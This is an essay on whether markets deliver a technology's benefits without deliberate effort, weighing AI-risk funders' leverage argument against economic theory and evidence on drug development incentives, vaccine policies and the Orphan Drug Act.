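# Do Markets Deliver a Technology's Benefits Without Deliberate Effort?

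## The claim that a technology's benefits arrive on their own

A new technology reaches people through a mixture of commerce, public spending and charity. Companies develop and sell products for profit. Governments pay for basic research, grant patents and buy some products for their citizens, while foundations and aid agencies pay for goods that poor people could not otherwise afford. Economists and public health researchers have long asked how much commerce would achieve without the other two. The question now has practical importance for people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to choose how to spend their money and time.

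A safety-minded organization (a company, foundation or charity that names reducing severe AI risk among its main aims) can put its limited effort into risk reduction or benefit delivery. Risk reduction is work to make severe harm from a technology less likely or less bad. Benefit delivery is deliberate work to create a technology's benefits, or to bring them to people sooner or more widely. Some people who work on AI risk find the choice fairly easy. They reason that companies will supply AI's benefits because they stand to make a great deal of money from them, so scarce effort should go to the risks.

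### The premise in its holders' words

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly states this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gives four reasons why he and Anthropic have talked more about AI's risks than its benefits, and the first is to "maximize leverage". Many of the benefits, though not all, seem inevitable to him unless the risks derail everything, because powerful market forces drive the technology. The risks, however, "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood."

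His other three reasons are that talk of benefits sounds like propaganda, grandiosity, or science fiction when it comes from an AI company. All four reasons explain what Amodei chooses to talk about, not how to divide a budget, but the leverage reason extends naturally to budgets. Firms will supply many of AI's benefits whether or not anyone else tries to, but whether AI causes a disaster depends on what people do now. So an extra hour or dollar changes more if it goes to the risks. This reasoning depends on how much of the benefit would arrive anyway, so it can hold even if the benefits are enormous, as Amodei thinks they could be. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

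In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which chose causes by how important, tractable and neglected they were. Karnofsky expected AI to do good on balance, through better medical diagnosis, fewer road accidents and faster science. But universities and companies already supported a large field of AI research, while only a few organizations worked on the dangers. The project would therefore focus on risks, because that aspect of AI research "seems most neglected at the moment".

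Karnofsky's version of the claim is weaker than Amodei's. It requires only that many more people already work on the benefits, not that the benefits are inevitable. But a large number of AI researchers does not show that many people are working to get AI's benefits to those who cannot pay.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the strongest version of this claim in a June 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) reported on. He accepted that only a wealthy elite would have access to AI at first, but argued that greed would lead companies to seek the largest possible market and cut prices until "everyone gets the thing", as happened with cars, radio and computers. He thought the biggest risk was investing in AI too slowly, and he wanted the United States to adopt it as fast as possible. The premise about markets therefore does not settle where effort should go. Amodei's conclusion that it should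 go to the risks also depends on his claim that people can do a lot about the dangers.

### Where Amodei stops

The essay that contains the leverage argument also contains most of the objections a critic might raise. After predicting a wave of cures, Amodei asks whether everyone will have access to them. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich countries and did little for the poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but says this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, and that AI developers should help. In his most hopeful economic scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he calls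 "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

In his historical examples, mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa through the market, without help from philanthropists, while top-down campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. He is more confident that access will widen within rich countries, partly because markets there tend to bring prices down and partly because governments there respond to voters and can run universal access programmes. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance peace and democracy without deliberate effort.

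Amodei returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who raised the worry that legislators might panic and ban even profitable benefits. A bill in Tennessee, for instance, would have made it an offence to train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei mostly disagreed about rich countries, arguing that regulators find it hard to stop something that is clearly the best option available and makes a lot of money. He had campaigned for controls on the export of AI chips to China and considered the case for them very clear, but the United States sold the chips anyway, he said, because the sales were worth so much. He did worry that AI may discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle them. He worried more about the developing world, which he thinks lacks functioning markets, and said that delivering medicines there "won't happen on its own".

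Yet later in the same conversation with Patel he said that technology and the market "will deliver all the fundamental benefits", almost faster than people can take them, and that policy should concentrate on distribution, political freedom and rights. The two remarks are consistent if a benefit counts as delivered once the product exists and somebody can buy it, with distribution treated separately. That is a reasonable way to talk, but it makes the premise much narrower than it first sounds, because a cure would count as delivered even though patients in countries where nobody sells it have not benefited.

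### Benefits that markets would not supply

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, then working at OpenAI, similarly expected businesses to search vigorously for profitable uses of AI and to find them without help, but he drew a different lesson. He reasoned that someone who wants to do good should care about what their actions change compared with doing nothing, so he set those uses aside. In a series of posts on "AI Benefits", he used the phrase for the good that people would not get from profit-seeking by default.

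Under this definition, what counts as an AI Benefit depends on the actor's motive, not its legal form. A for-profit company that acts charitably can supply AI Benefits, and O'Keefe thought large AI developers might be rather good at it. He also excluded attempts to change the market's incentives, as a carbon price does for emissions. He acknowledged that such changes might do the most good, but few benefactors other than governments can make them.

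O'Keefe wrote that markets will "by definition" generally not provide AI Benefits. A commenter replied that this is false if "AI Benefits" means good things from AI. Markets produce on a far larger scale than philanthropy and more efficiently, the commenter argued, so they might well supply nearly all of the good that AI does. O'Keefe agreed and narrowed his wording.

The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the market's share of the total and the other concerns what a benefactor can add. The counterfactual, or what would have happened without the action being judged, links them. Suppose a new drug can do 100 units of good, and commerce will supply 90 of them. The commenter is right that the market delivers nearly all the benefit. A charity cannot take credit for those 90 units, but it can add some of the missing 10 or make the 90 come earlier. Whether either is a good use of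 its money depends on what the change would cost and what else the money could do, and the 90% figure doesn't measure these.

One of O'Keefe's reasons for the missing 10 is that companies respond to willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for a product, which depends on income as well as need. Suppose two people have the same infection, and treatment costs $100 to make and deliver. A company that wants a profit will treat the one who would pay $5,000 and not the one who has $20, although the illness is equally bad for both. A product's social value is its total benefit to everyone, whether or not they pay for it. Here it includes both recoveries and the infections that neighbours avoid. Economists call it a market failure when profit-seeking supplies too little of a product, or supplies it too late or at too high a price, compared with its social value. The term does not imply that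 anyone has behaved badly.

### Four questions inside one

To say that a technology's benefits "arrive" is to answer four questions at once, and the answers can differ for the same product.

To invent a product, somebody has to have the idea, pay for the research and carry it through trials. This can take a long time even when the raw material is already known. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing.

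Making a working product in quantity still takes factories, ingredients and a firm that finds it worthwhile to keep producing it. An approved medicine with only a few buyers may never get them.

Whether a technology reaches the people who need it depends on price, but also on clinics, roads, information and trust. Amodei thinks biomedicine has an unusually good record here, since people generally do use new treatments once they exist. He also worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, as some now refuse vaccines. Design decisions made in the laboratory can also affect how hard a product is to deliver. For example, a malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would be much simpler to distribute than treatment, which patients need each time they catch the disease.

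Andreessen predicts that everyone will get the technology eventually, but he doesn't say when. Delay is easy to overlook when the final outcome looks certain. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, introducing it five years sooner would save 500,000 people, even if the treatment was inevitable. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, which was very fast by the usual standard, but Amodei thinks about two months would have been better.

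### What the default already contains

The default outcome is what would happen if people acted only because of profit or existing policy. It includes what governments already do, and in medicine, at least, researchers rarely get to observe a market without government involvement. Governments grant patents, which are temporary monopolies that stop competitors from copying a new drug as soon as it goes on sale. Public money pays for much of the basic science that companies build on. Regulators decide which drugs may be sold, and public insurers buy many of them.

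In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei credits private philanthropy such as the Gates Foundation and public programmes such as PEPFAR, the United States government's programme against HIV and AIDS abroad, with saving tens of millions of lives in the developing world. PEPFAR is existing policy, so it belongs to the default as long as the government continues it. A new gift from the Gates Foundation falls outside the default, because the foundation acts neither for profit nor under a policy already in force. But the foundation's past gifts helped produce the record that researchers now study.

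This makes it easy to give too much credit to either the market or deliberate effort. When a medicine spreads across a continent, an observer may credit the market with an aid agency's work, while someone who reads the agency's annual report may credit the agency with sales that would have happened anyway.

Governments and donors can further blur the border between markets and deliberate effort by changing what companies find profitable. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so the funder loses the money if it fails. Pull funding is promised in advance but paid only if someone delivers a specified result, so the developer carries the risk of failure. One form is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidize purchases of a product that meets set standards, usually in return for a capped price. Another is the subscription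 payment, a fixed fee for access to a medicine regardless of how much of it doctors use. A company that pursues a pull payment is seeking profit in the ordinary way, while the funder is engaged in benefit delivery. Asking what the company would have done without the offer is more useful than asking which of them was responsible for the product.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on whether a technology's benefits arrive on their own is indirect, because nobody can rerun history with the market left alone, and each kind of evidence has different weaknesses. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which profit and social value diverge, but not how often those conditions hold or how large the gap is.

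A natural experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It uses an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new law, that makes some products more profitable but not similar ones. The United States created one when it introduced special incentives for orphan drugs, which treat diseases rare enough to qualify. If research then rises for rare diseases but not for comparable common ones, the incentive is the likely cause. Such a study measures how companies respond to a change in reward, not whether they were doing enough research before it.

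Counts of new medicines bear more directly on that. Researchers can compare the number of drugs that companies and public bodies have developed for neglected tropical diseases with the harm those diseases do. These diseases are a group of infections, listed by the World Health Organization, that mostly affect poor people in warm countries. But a low count could reflect difficult biology as well as patients' poverty, and a high count could be due to donors. Company histories help separate these explanations because they show what a firm's managers and investors did when a useful product did not make money. However, people tend to write up the spectacular cases, so the available histories are a skewed sample.

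Evaluations of a particular programme, such as an advance market commitment, compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it. The result depends heavily on that estimate, and reasonable people can disagree widely about it. Price experiments have less of this problem because researchers offer the same product to different people at randomly chosen prices, so they can attribute differences in uptake to price. These experiments usually cover only a few places, and because they require a product that already exists, researchers can use them to study access but not invention.

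Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where products are expensive to test and need a regulator's approval before they reach patients. Software differs in both respects, so findings about drugs apply to AI only to the extent that the reasons behind them also apply. Data on AI itself avoid this problem but cover only a few years. Usage records can show which countries and occupations have adopted AI systems and what people ask them to do, but researchers also have to follow the users over time to learn whether they are better off as a result.

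## What economic theory predicts about profit and public benefit

Economists have strong reasons to expect a great deal from markets. One is that prices help coordinate people when the facts that matter for deciding what to make, and who should use it, are scattered among millions of them. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine stands idle. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could collect such facts, partly because statistics leave out the details of time and place that make them useful. Prices let people respond to many of these facts without anyone collecting them. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of users use less of it without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people who have never heard of the tin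 shortage also adjust.

Another reason is competition. Hayek observed that keeping costs down takes constant effort, and that a careless manager can easily waste the margin a firm's profit depends on. Competitors put pressure on firms to make that effort. A firm that finds a cheaper method can undercut its rivals, the rivals copy the method, and the price falls towards the new cost. Andreessen relies on this process when he predicts that companies will cut the price of AI until everyone has it.

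In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of the gain from innovation reaches users. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns by innovating, on top of an ordinary return on its capital. Nordhaus reasoned that a firm with a cheaper method keeps part of the saving until competitors catch up. He wrote equations linking this extra profit to productivity growth and fitted them to data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and he judged that their share then shrank by about 20% a year. Over the long run they kept about 2.2% of the surplus, meaning the value of innovations to society minus the cost of producing them. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again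 concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the gain.

Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on a market-minded economics blog, restated the result as a price, with society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. For products that exist, this is excellent news, because the public gets most of the value and companies keep only a small share.

But the same figure is a reason to worry about relying on profit to get things invented. A firm compares projects by what it can keep. Suppose it could keep 1% of a project worth $1 billion to users, or 20% of one worth $100 million. It would earn $10 million from the first and $20 million from the second, so it picks the project that does a tenth as much good. Nordhaus's figure can't show how often this happens, because it is an average over innovations that somebody made. Drug companies, with their strong patents, probably keep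 more than 2%. Cafe Hayek also reports Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators accept such a small share because they are too optimistic, which would mean that some useful products exist because their inventors overestimated their chances.

### When a firm invests

A firm invests in a new product if the revenue it expects exceeds the cost, while society gains if the expected social value exceeds the cost. These expected amounts account for the chance of failure, so a drug that would earn $1 billion but has a one-in-ten chance of working has an expected revenue of $100 million. If the cost is higher than the expected revenue but lower than the expected social value, no firm develops the product, even though it would be worth having.

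A hypothetical example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Disease A has 100,000 patients, each of whom would pay $20,000 for a cure. Disease B is just as severe and has 10 million much poorer patients, each of whom would pay $20. Assume both drugs are certain to work and cost almost nothing to manufacture.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Most each would pay | $20,000 | $20 |
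| Revenue | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Profit if development costs $1 billion | $1 billion | loss of $800 million |
| Profit if development costs $150 million | $1.85 billion | $50 million |

A company spends $1 billion developing the drug for disease A and ignores disease B, though a drug for B would help 100 times as many people. If a cure is worth as much to each of them as to a patient with A, the drug for B has a social value of $200 billion. Hayek's price system works perfectly here, in the sense that it accurately transmits what buyers will pay, but it can't transmit the needs of people who have no money to spend on a cure.

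If the development cost falls to $150 million, the company develops both drugs. This may be the best argument for expecting AI's benefits to reach poor people without special effort. Cheaper research makes some neglected products profitable without anyone becoming more generous. The lower cost also changes what a donor can achieve. A gift of slightly more than $800 million would get the drug for B developed at the higher cost, but at the lower cost it would pay for something the company would have done anyway.

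The margin on B is thin. If the drug has only a 70% chance of working, its expected revenue drops to $140 million and the company won't develop it. A disease like B with 1 million patients would bring in only $20 million, so companies would neglect it even at the lower cost. And since A now earns $1.85 billion, a company that is short of scientists or trial sites will use them on diseases like A first. Revenue is also uncertain because a large buyer may force the price down after the company has spent its money. The rule still clearly predicts that more expected revenue should bring more research, and researchers have tested this by watching what companies do when a market grows.

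### Knowledge that others can copy

Revenue falls short of social value not only when buyers are poor but also when research benefits firms that didn't pay for it. Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* examines research that aims at understanding rather than a particular product. The results of such research are hard to predict. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally gave some birds a weakened culture. They recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. A firm that pays for basic research may learn something valuable to an industry it has no part in. Nelson therefore expected that mainly firms with many different products would do basic research, and that even they would do too little because much of the value would go to others.

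Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, generalized the argument. Inventors produce information, which is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its value until she knows it, and by then she has it for free. Any buyer can also reproduce it cheaply and become a competitor. The law can only partly solve these problems. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the discovery, and so does a second inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals. To reward the first inventor fully, a patent office would have to identify everyone who benefits and make them pay, but real patent laws cover much less than this.

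Risk also discourages investment in research. Investors can spread ordinary risks through insurance, but nobody will insure a laboratory against failure, because the laboratory would then have less reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. He concluded that a free enterprise economy will invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are used only in more research.

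Arrow also compared a monopolist with an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. The monopolist already earns a profit, and part of what a new product earned would only replace it. If the old product earns $100 million and a better one would earn $130 million, the monopolist gains $30 million by inventing it, while an outsider would gain the full $130 million. This suggests that a company with a profitable treatment for a chronic disease has a weak incentive to look for a cure. Nelson had thought that monopolists might be better placed to do basic research, because they can wait until a discovery becomes useful. Both effects can be real, and theory alone does not determine which is larger.

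Nearly half a century later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his early work. But he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the results of basic science. American patents had come to cover, for example, an antibody that recognizes stem cells and is useful mainly to other researchers. Standard theory treats a patent as a bargain in which users pay higher prices and society gets more invention. Nelson warned that a patent on a research tool may slow invention, because its owner can stop competing researchers from using it.

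He also came to think that the term "market failure" was one-sided, because it treats markets as the normal source of new technology and universities as a remedy for when markets don't work. Universities and public laboratories have their own traditions and methods, and much of industry's progress starts from their work.

### Third parties and patent prices

Other gaps appear even when an invention is easy to protect and its buyers have money. A person who buys a vaccination also protects her neighbours, who pay nothing. If the vaccination is worth $30 to her and $50 to them, and costs $40 to supply, no company can sell it to her at a profit, even though it would do $80 worth of good. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities.

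In theory, externalities can also make profit too large a reward, so that firms do too much of some things. A factory may make money from a product even though its pollution does more harm than the product does good. In research, a company can take over an entire market with a machine that is only slightly cheaper to make than its rivals' machines. Most of its profit is then profit that its rivals have lost, and the public gains very little. Several firms may also race to the same discovery and duplicate one another's work.

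Patents also create a gap between profit and public benefit, because the higher prices that reward inventors shut some people out. For example, a pill might cost $2 to make, with 2 million patients willing to pay $100 for it and another 8 million willing to pay $10. A company that must charge everyone the same price earns $196 million at $100 and $80 million at $10, so it charges $100, and 8 million people go without a pill even though they would have paid five times what it costs to make. If the company could charge the poorer patients $10 without their reselling the pills to the richer ones, it would serve everybody and earn $260 million. Charging different prices can therefore sometimes widen access and raise profit together. But Arrow saw that an underlying conflict remains, because once an invention exists, the best price for using the knowledge is zero, and at that price nobody has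 a commercial reason to produce it.

### The return on research as a whole

These gaps pull in different directions. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate their combined effect with a thought experiment. If the United States stopped all innovation for a year and then resumed with the same projects, it would save a year's spending on research and development, about 2.7% of national income. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so income in every future year would be about 1.8% lower than without the pause. Discounted at 5% a year, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives 13.3, so each dollar of research returns about $13 to society on average.

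This method has the advantage of counting failed projects along with successful ones, and profits taken from rivals cancel out. Its main weakness is that it assumes research causes all of the growth. Jones and Summers test several corrections. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only once firms have built new equipment around them, and the equipment counts as a cost, it falls to about $4. Allowing for longer lives and for quality improvements that price statistics miss can push it above $20. They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and find it hard to get below $4. That floor is a little optimistic, because they concede that some productivity growth may come without research spending, from improvements that workers make on the job. If half of productivity growth came this way, the $4 would become $2.

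Funders need to know what an additional dollar of research would return, which is harder to estimate. The return depends on how quickly extra research becomes repetitive and on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Under a range of assumptions, Jones and Summers estimate it at between $3.70 and $11.40, before correcting for delay or equipment. Even with those corrections, the case that society would gain from more research looks strong.

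Jones and Summers acknowledge that the calculation does not show which research to add. It also measures gains mainly through American income, so a cure for disease B, whose patients have $20 each and live outside the United States, would add very little to the measured gains.

### Who chooses the direction

According to a famous economic theorem, markets distribute resources efficiently under idealized conditions. "Efficiently" means only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is compatible with great poverty. Korinek (2019) points out in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem applies to resources that already exist, not to technological progress, so there is no theoretical reason to expect profit to lead inventors to the most socially desirable inventions.

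Korinek rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course, because people decide what to invent and how. He suggests that society may want to work on inventions that fail the market test but greatly benefit many people, a description that fits the drug for B. His main concern is workers, since an invention can raise total output while lowering many people's wages. Governments could favour technologies that make workers more valuable, through the research they fund, the products they buy and the taxes they set. He admits that it can be hard to tell in advance how an invention will affect jobs.

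An alternative to steering is to let firms invent what they like and then redistribute the money. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find in a theoretical model that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point redistribution becomes the better policy. A similar choice arises in the two-disease example. Giving each of B's patients $80 would cost $800 million, which equals the shortfall on the drug. The company would break even if all the patients spent the money on the drug, but they might prefer to spend it on food.

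### Governments and donors also fail

A gap between profit and social value means that somebody could do better than the market, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will. Officials and donors lack the knowledge that Hayek described as scattered among many people, and they spend other people's money or answer to no customers. A foundation may not find out that it has funded something useless, whereas a company that makes something useless loses sales.

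Arrow thought that governments or other non-profit bodies had to finance research, but he could offer them little guidance on how much to spend beyond looking at past returns. Charles Hitch, his colleague at the RAND Corporation, described in a published comment how military procurement had gone wrong. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner of a flying contest got a production contract. By the early 1960s the Air Force was choosing winners from drawings and reimbursing their costs. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic bids, and the winner then faced no competition. The old contest resembled pull funding, which rewards results, while the new system resembled push funding, which covers the costs of research. The system changed because developing a new aircraft or missile could now cost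 up to $2 billion, more than any company could risk.

Some critics doubt that governments need to fund science at all. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, disputes the model in which public money produces science, science produces technology and technology produces growth. It argues that the evidence did not support this model even in 1945, when it shaped American policy. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of similar arguments by Terence Kealey, grants part of his case but gives American agriculture as a counterexample. It adds that private companies develop nearly all modern medicines but rely heavily on publicly funded research. ITIF's *Five Free-Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) also argues that public research draws in private money instead of displacing it, because firms build on the discoveries. The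 National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) called several of the theoretical objections serious but still concluded that markets alone would put too little into expanding knowledge.

How much the objection matters depends on the size of the gap. If the drug for disease B costs the original $1 billion to develop and a clumsy donor wastes another $800 million getting it made, the total is $1.8 billion. A cure worth $500 to each patient does $5 billion of good, so the project is still well worth having. A cure worth only $150 to each patient does $1.5 billion of good, which justifies the $1 billion a competent donor would spend but not the clumsy donor's $1.8 billion.

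## Natural experiments on market size and the Orphan Drug Act

Diseases with large drug sales also tend to have many drugs, but this correlation doesn't by itself show that companies develop more drugs where they expect to earn more. The sales may be large because the drugs are good. When scientists discover how a disease works and several companies turn the discovery into effective pills, sales and the number of drugs rise together, even if no company looked at the size of the market beforehand.

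A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a change in the market that science did not cause. Suppose a government starts paying for vaccinations against one disease, for reasons unrelated to research, and trials of new vaccines against it rise from two a year to seven. Better science might explain some of the increase. If trials for similar diseases that the policy did not cover rose from two a year to four, then general trends probably account for two of the five extra trials and the policy for the other three. This works only if trials for both would have followed the same trend without the policy, so researchers spend much of their effort checking that.

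### An ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boom generation to measure changes in the market for different drugs. Young and middle-aged people take different drugs, so as this generation grew older between 1970 and 2000, the market for some drugs shrank and the market for others grew. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and estimated how much people of each age used each category. They held these patterns fixed and let only the number and incomes of people in each age group change. This gave them a measure of potential market size that couldn't rise just because someone invented a better drug.

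They then counted drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the potential market for a category grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. Approvals of drugs with a new active ingredient, which are a better measure of invention, rose by 4% to 6%. Approvals of these drugs responded most strongly to what the market's size would be five years later. This fits with companies planning ahead, which was easy to do because the future customers had already been born.

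The estimates barely changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding, but they depend heavily on including antibiotics. Without antibiotics, the estimate for all new non-generic drugs fell from 3.8% to 1.7%, and its margin of error included zero. The estimate for new active ingredients stayed near 4% but also became too imprecise to rule out chance.

The study also measures how companies divided their research between kinds of drug, which may differ from how much research they did in total. For example, a company that moves its chemists from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged has responded to the market without doing any more research. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for trends that affected all categories, the response fell to between 0.2% and 0.4%, though they thought other changes over the period explained at least part of this drop.

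### Three vaccine policies

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein studied sudden policy changes instead of slow population changes. She looked at three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate people harmed by certain childhood vaccines, which protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to use existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that new technology had prompted the policies.

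Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies increased that number by about 1.2, measured against 26 diseases they did not affect. The result was much the same when Finkelstein compared the affected diseases only with those that scientists had considered promising vaccine targets. After seven years, approvals of new vaccines had risen too.

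The response was small in dollar terms. For each extra dollar a year that companies could expect to earn from vaccines against a disease, they spent about six cents more a year developing them. Finkelstein suggests that companies may have had only a few candidates they could test cheaply. A new vaccine also has only about a 40% chance of approval once trials begin, and if approved, it has to share the market with others.

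She found no clear increase in animal testing or in patents, the earlier stages of research. Her data on these stages were weaker, so she may have missed a modest effect. But the trials began within about a year of each policy, too soon for companies to have invented anything in response. Most of the early increase came from firms that already sold vaccines and probably had shelved some unfinished projects. People in the industry told her that companies routinely set vaccines aside after animal tests when they don't look commercially viable.

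More research did not always bring more benefit. Finkelstein judged the extra research on the hepatitis B vaccine, about $20 million a year, to be wasted because the existing vaccine was already about 95% effective and the new recommendation led to nearly universal vaccination. The extra research let companies take customers from one another. This loss was small compared with the roughly $7 billion a year that she estimated wider use of the existing vaccine was worth.

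Flu was different, because the old vaccine was only 58% effective. Finkelstein credited the Medicare policy with a new nasal vaccine, approved in 2003, that was 85% effective in healthy adults, and valued the improvement at more than $4 billion a year. For this estimate, she assumed that the FDA would soon approve the vaccine for older people and that all older Americans who got vaccinated would use it. The FDA licensed it only for people under 50, so most of that benefit did not materialize as she expected.

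### Why the estimates differ

Both studies looked only at the United States. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used drug sales in 14 countries and estimated what each drug would earn over its commercial life. Because a good drug increases sales in its own market, they predicted each market's size from population, national income and deaths from the diseases concerned. They found that a market 10% larger attracts only about 2.3% more new drugs.

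The ratio between these two percentages, called an elasticity, is 0.23 here, while Acemoglu and Linn's figure for non-generic drugs is about 4.

| Study | What made the market grow | What the researchers counted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing and income growth in the United States, 1970–2000 | New non-generic drugs | About 4% more for a 1% larger potential market |
| Finkelstein | Three US vaccine policies | New clinical trials | About 1.2 more a year per disease, from a base of 0.5 |
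| Dubois and colleagues | Population, income and deaths in 14 countries | New active ingredients | 0.23% more for 1% more expected revenue |

Much of the gap arises because the studies measure market size differently. Acemoglu and Linn measured how much ageing and incomes alone would change the size of a market. In separate data, they found that when this potential market grew by 1%, actual drug use grew by about 4%, perhaps partly because new drugs gave people more reason to see a doctor. If so, drug approvals rose roughly in proportion to the actual market, and the elasticity is about 1 instead of 4.

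That is still about four times the estimate from Dubois and colleagues. They point out that when more drugs compete for the same patients, prices fall and each drug earns less, so the number of drugs should grow more slowly than the market. Companies may also duplicate one another's work or run out of easy ideas. They doubt the elasticity could be as high as 4, because inventing drugs would then have to get cheaper as companies invent more of them. This objection is much weaker against an elasticity of 1. The estimates also cover different countries and years, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

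Finkelstein's result isn't directly comparable, because she counted trials. A company with a candidate ready can start a trial fairly quickly, but most trials do not produce a new vaccine, so the number of trials can respond more strongly than the number of finished products.

The lower elasticity implies that one more drug requires a lot of extra revenue, which Dubois and colleagues put at $2.5 billion over the drug's life, or about $200 million a year for 20 years. They checked this against accounting estimates that a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop. If making and selling the drug uses up half the revenue, a company would need to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, which is reasonably close to their figure. For many diseases of the poor, ordinary drug sales could never bring in that much.

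### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Companies can also neglect patients whose insurers would pay for treatment. A patent normally lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one before they test a drug on people, so a long trial shortens the time they can sell without competition. Suppose two drugs would each earn $500 million a year under patent. If the first takes five years to develop and the second takes 15, the first earns $7.5 billion over its 15 remaining years of patent and the second earns $2.5 billion over five, though the second may do patients more good.

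Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, tested this idea on cancer. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer tend to be short, because researchers soon learn whether the drug extends patients' lives. Trials for early-stage cancer may take many years, and trials of prevention even longer. Early and late cancers also differ in how urgently patients need treatment and in how well scientists understand them, so no single comparison would settle the question. Budish and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence and concluded that private research is skewed away from long projects, and that patients appear to lose many years of life as a result.

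They suggest two causes: the patent term is fixed, and companies may care more about quick returns than society should. Governments could change patents so that slow projects get as much protection as fast ones, or subsidize long trials. Regulators could also accept surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, measured in place of survival. This would shorten trials, but a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer, so regulators need good evidence that the sign predicts survival.

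This bias arises by default even in the world's richest drug market. More buyers or higher incomes would not remove it, because they would also raise the value of short projects.

### What the Orphan Drug Act offers

Markets are less likely to produce drugs for rare diseases, since a trial costs about the same whether a disease has 5,000 patients or 5 million. By 1982 the FDA had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases. Companies sometimes left promising drugs undeveloped because they couldn't patent them or because the trials would cost more than the sales would bring in. People called these "orphan" drugs. Patient groups and doctors lobbied Congress, which passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983.

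At first a company had to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. This was difficult and expensive, and few companies tried. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, which covers any disease with fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019) note in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* that government inspectors later called the number arbitrary. Officials had based it on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The threshold is also a poor guide to profit, because a drug with 150,000 well-insured patients can make a lot of money.

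One of the Act's two main incentives is seven years of exclusivity after approval, during which the FDA will not approve the same drug from another company for the same rare disease. This works like pull funding because a company gets it only for a successful drug, but patients and insurers pay for it through higher prices. Exclusivity is most valuable for drugs with weak patents or none. In a 2008 study, Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues found that it had only a modest overall effect on how long orphan drugs stayed free of competition. Of the orphan drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, only 18% had exclusivity that outlasted their patents, down from 50% two decades earlier.

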